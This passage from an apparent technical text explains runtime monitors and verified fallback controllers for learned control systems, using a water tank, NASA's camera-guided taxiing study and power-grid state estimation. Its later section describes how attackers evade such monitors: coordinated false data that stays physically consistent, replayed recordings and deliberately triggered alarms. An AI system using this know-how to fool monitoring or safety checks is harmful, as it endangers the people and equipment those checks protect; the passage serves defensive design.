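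In the tank, the level rises by at most 0.05 metres per second. A departure may begin just after a reading, so detection can take 10 seconds. If the drain pump takes another 5 seconds to reach full speed, the level can rise by 0.75 metres in those 15 seconds. The drain then removes water as fast as the inlet supplies it, so b is zero. With a gauge error of 0.05 metres, the switch must happen at a reading of 9.2 metres or lower.

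This calculation assumes that the inflow stays within its limit, which is a precondition for the fallback controller. If the alarm comes from the burst water main, this precondition has been violated along with the network's, so the drain cannot keep up and the tank overflows however early the switch happens. This case needs another safeguard, such as a wide enough overflow pipe.

Likewise, braking prevents a crash only if the gap still exceeds the braking distance when the brakes take effect. In general, every state the machine can reach between the departure and the completed switch must satisfy the fallback controller's precondition. If the fallback controller reads the faulty gauge, its precondition no longer holds either, so it should use a different sensor or none. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for an aircraft on a taxiway but not in the air.

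Recent proposals keep this arrangement for much larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring the learned controller and keeping a verified controller ready to take over. They also want the sensor quality and environmental conditions that each learned component assumes to be documented, and the component to report "unknown" or a degraded status when those assumptions fail. The paper is a research agenda, so it does not establish how reliably a large model would detect such a failure.

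### NASA's centreline-tracking study

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann apply these ideas to a camera-guided taxiing system like those described earlier. They ran the system in a flight simulator, where each trip down the runway takes about three minutes. A statistical program chose new test cases near the boundary between success and failure, and they derived the monitor's limits from the results.

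The monitor checks quantities that conventional software can measure, together with the network's outputs. Some of its conditions are these:

| Monitored condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The local time is between 9:00 and 14:30 | Shadows later in the day differ from those in the training images |
| Image brightness and blur are within limits | The camera may face darkness, glare or fog |
| The starting position lies in a region found by simulation | From outside it, the aircraft may stray more than 40 feet from the centreline |
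| The estimates neither jump nor stay constant for long | Either may indicate a fault |
| The aircraft is not near the right edge and pointing right for more than 10 seconds | It might leave the runway |

The time limit shows how such a condition arises. One network was trained only on images from 9:00. In simulation, the system performed well in the morning and even better around noon. Its success rate fell after 14:00 because the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that was absent from the network's training images. The published rule permits operation until 14:30, half an hour after the decline begins. The rule also uses time of day as a substitute for a condition on shadows, so it does not exclude an unfamiliar shadow from a parked vehicle at noon.

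He and Schumann extend the usual architecture by giving the switch two networks to choose from. The first performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens. The second is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor selects it when dirt appears in one of those areas. If neither network meets the requirements, the fallback controller takes over. The researchers treat the monitor's choice of network as assured, but the regions in which each network works well come from simulations, so the assurance is only as good as the simulated cases.

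Repeated switching could itself endanger the aircraft. In a version of the study presented in 2023, He and Schumann give an example of a rule to prevent this, under which the system may switch to the second network only if the image has been too blurred for at least 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. The later version also allows a gradual handover to avoid sudden steering movements.

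These precautions lengthen t in the formula for the margin. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while pointing 5 degrees to the right, so it drifts sideways at 0.44 metres per second. The monitor reads its signals once per second and waits 10 seconds before it acts on the edge condition, so the aircraft can drift for up to 11 seconds, or about 4.8 metres. If it has to stay within 40 feet (12.2 metres) of the centreline, the condition must apply from 7.4 metres outward, before any allowance for measurement error or for the fallback's own movement. At 10 degrees the drift is 9.6 metres, so the condition must apply from 2.6 metres outward. A fixed waiting time therefore suits small heading errors much better than large ones.

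The edge condition has a more basic weakness because it uses the network's own estimates of position and heading. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the condition stays satisfied while the aircraft drifts off the runway. The monitor also receives navigation data from sources such as GPS, but He and Schumann do not treat those measurements as verified. A condition that compares the two estimates of position, as the flow meters do for the tank, would catch many such errors.

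He and Schumann tolerate short violations to avoid too many false alarms. They explain how to design such a monitor, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't judge from the study how well this one works.

### False readings that obey the physics

The detection figures for digits and traffic signs come from images that nobody selected to defeat the monitor. An attacker can choose images to evade it, so a monitor that misses one unusual image in 100 during a test may miss every image an attacker sends. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, including any that an attacker chooses. An attacker who controls the tank's gauge signal could make the unmonitored network output any command up to 22, but a monitor that enforces the band prevents the command from exceeding 3.

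This protection works only if the network receives exactly the numbers the monitor checked and the attacker cannot change the monitor or its limits. If the attacker can shift each reading by only a limited amount, engineers can treat the shift like a gauge error and widen the precondition to cover the largest possible shift. They can't use a calculation that assumes random, independent errors, because the attacker chooses the errors.

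However, the proof concerns the command for the reported level, not the true one, so an attacker can imitate the stuck gauge and let the tank overflow. Between readings, each level can move by at most 0.5 metres, so the gap between them can grow by at most 1 metre. But the limit on change doesn't restrict how large the gap becomes over time.

Comparing several instruments makes deception harder. Power grid operators have long done this, since they usually have more measurements than they need to calculate the state of the grid. A program called a state estimator finds the state that best fits the measurements. If a meter fails, its reading disagrees with the others, and the mismatch left after fitting reveals it. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that this check can fail against a coordinated attack. If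 the false measurements together describe another state that the equations allow, they cause no additional mismatch, because they still agree with each other.

Learned models have the same problem. *ConAML*, a 2021 paper, used simulations of a power grid and a water treatment plant to study manipulated inputs that satisfy linear physical constraints. These inputs still substantially reduced the learned models' performance. Enforcing a precondition therefore excludes physically impossible inputs, but the attacker can still choose from the smaller set that remains. A proof guarantees that no input in that set violates the postcondition. However, if the postcondition is as crude as f ≤ 3, the attacker can still cause a poor command that satisfies it.

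One defence is to protect some of the measurements so well that an attacker cannot alter them. For a common linear model of the grid, Bobba, Rogers and colleagues proved in 2010 that an operator can detect these coordinated attacks if and only if the protected measurements include a set just sufficient to determine the state. Any false state would conflict with at least one measurement in that set. The operator therefore does not have to protect every meter, but has to choose the protected ones carefully.

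In the tank, trusted flow meters would be enough only for a short time. Their errors can add up to 0.02 metres to the error in the calculated level each interval, so after 50 intervals, or about eight minutes, the level may be wrong by a metre. A separate float switch at 9 metres avoids this drift. It detects only whether the water has reached that height, but an attacker who controls the gauge cannot change the switch's signal unless the two share wiring or software.

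Operators can also test whether the readings respond to what the machine does. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this in 2009 to detect an attacker who replays old recordings. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks that the measurements reflect them. If the tank's pump briefly removes more water, the reported level should fall slightly, and an old recording will not show that fall. The random changes make control a little less efficient, and they do not help against an attacker who knows the current commands and can calculate the expected response.

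Finally, an attacker may trigger the alarm on purpose. False readings that violate the precondition force a switch to the fallback controller, which may stop a taxiing aircraft on an active runway even though the monitor has worked as designed. The fallback controller must therefore remain safe for as long as the false readings continue, and the decision to return control to the network should not depend on the suspect sensor alone.
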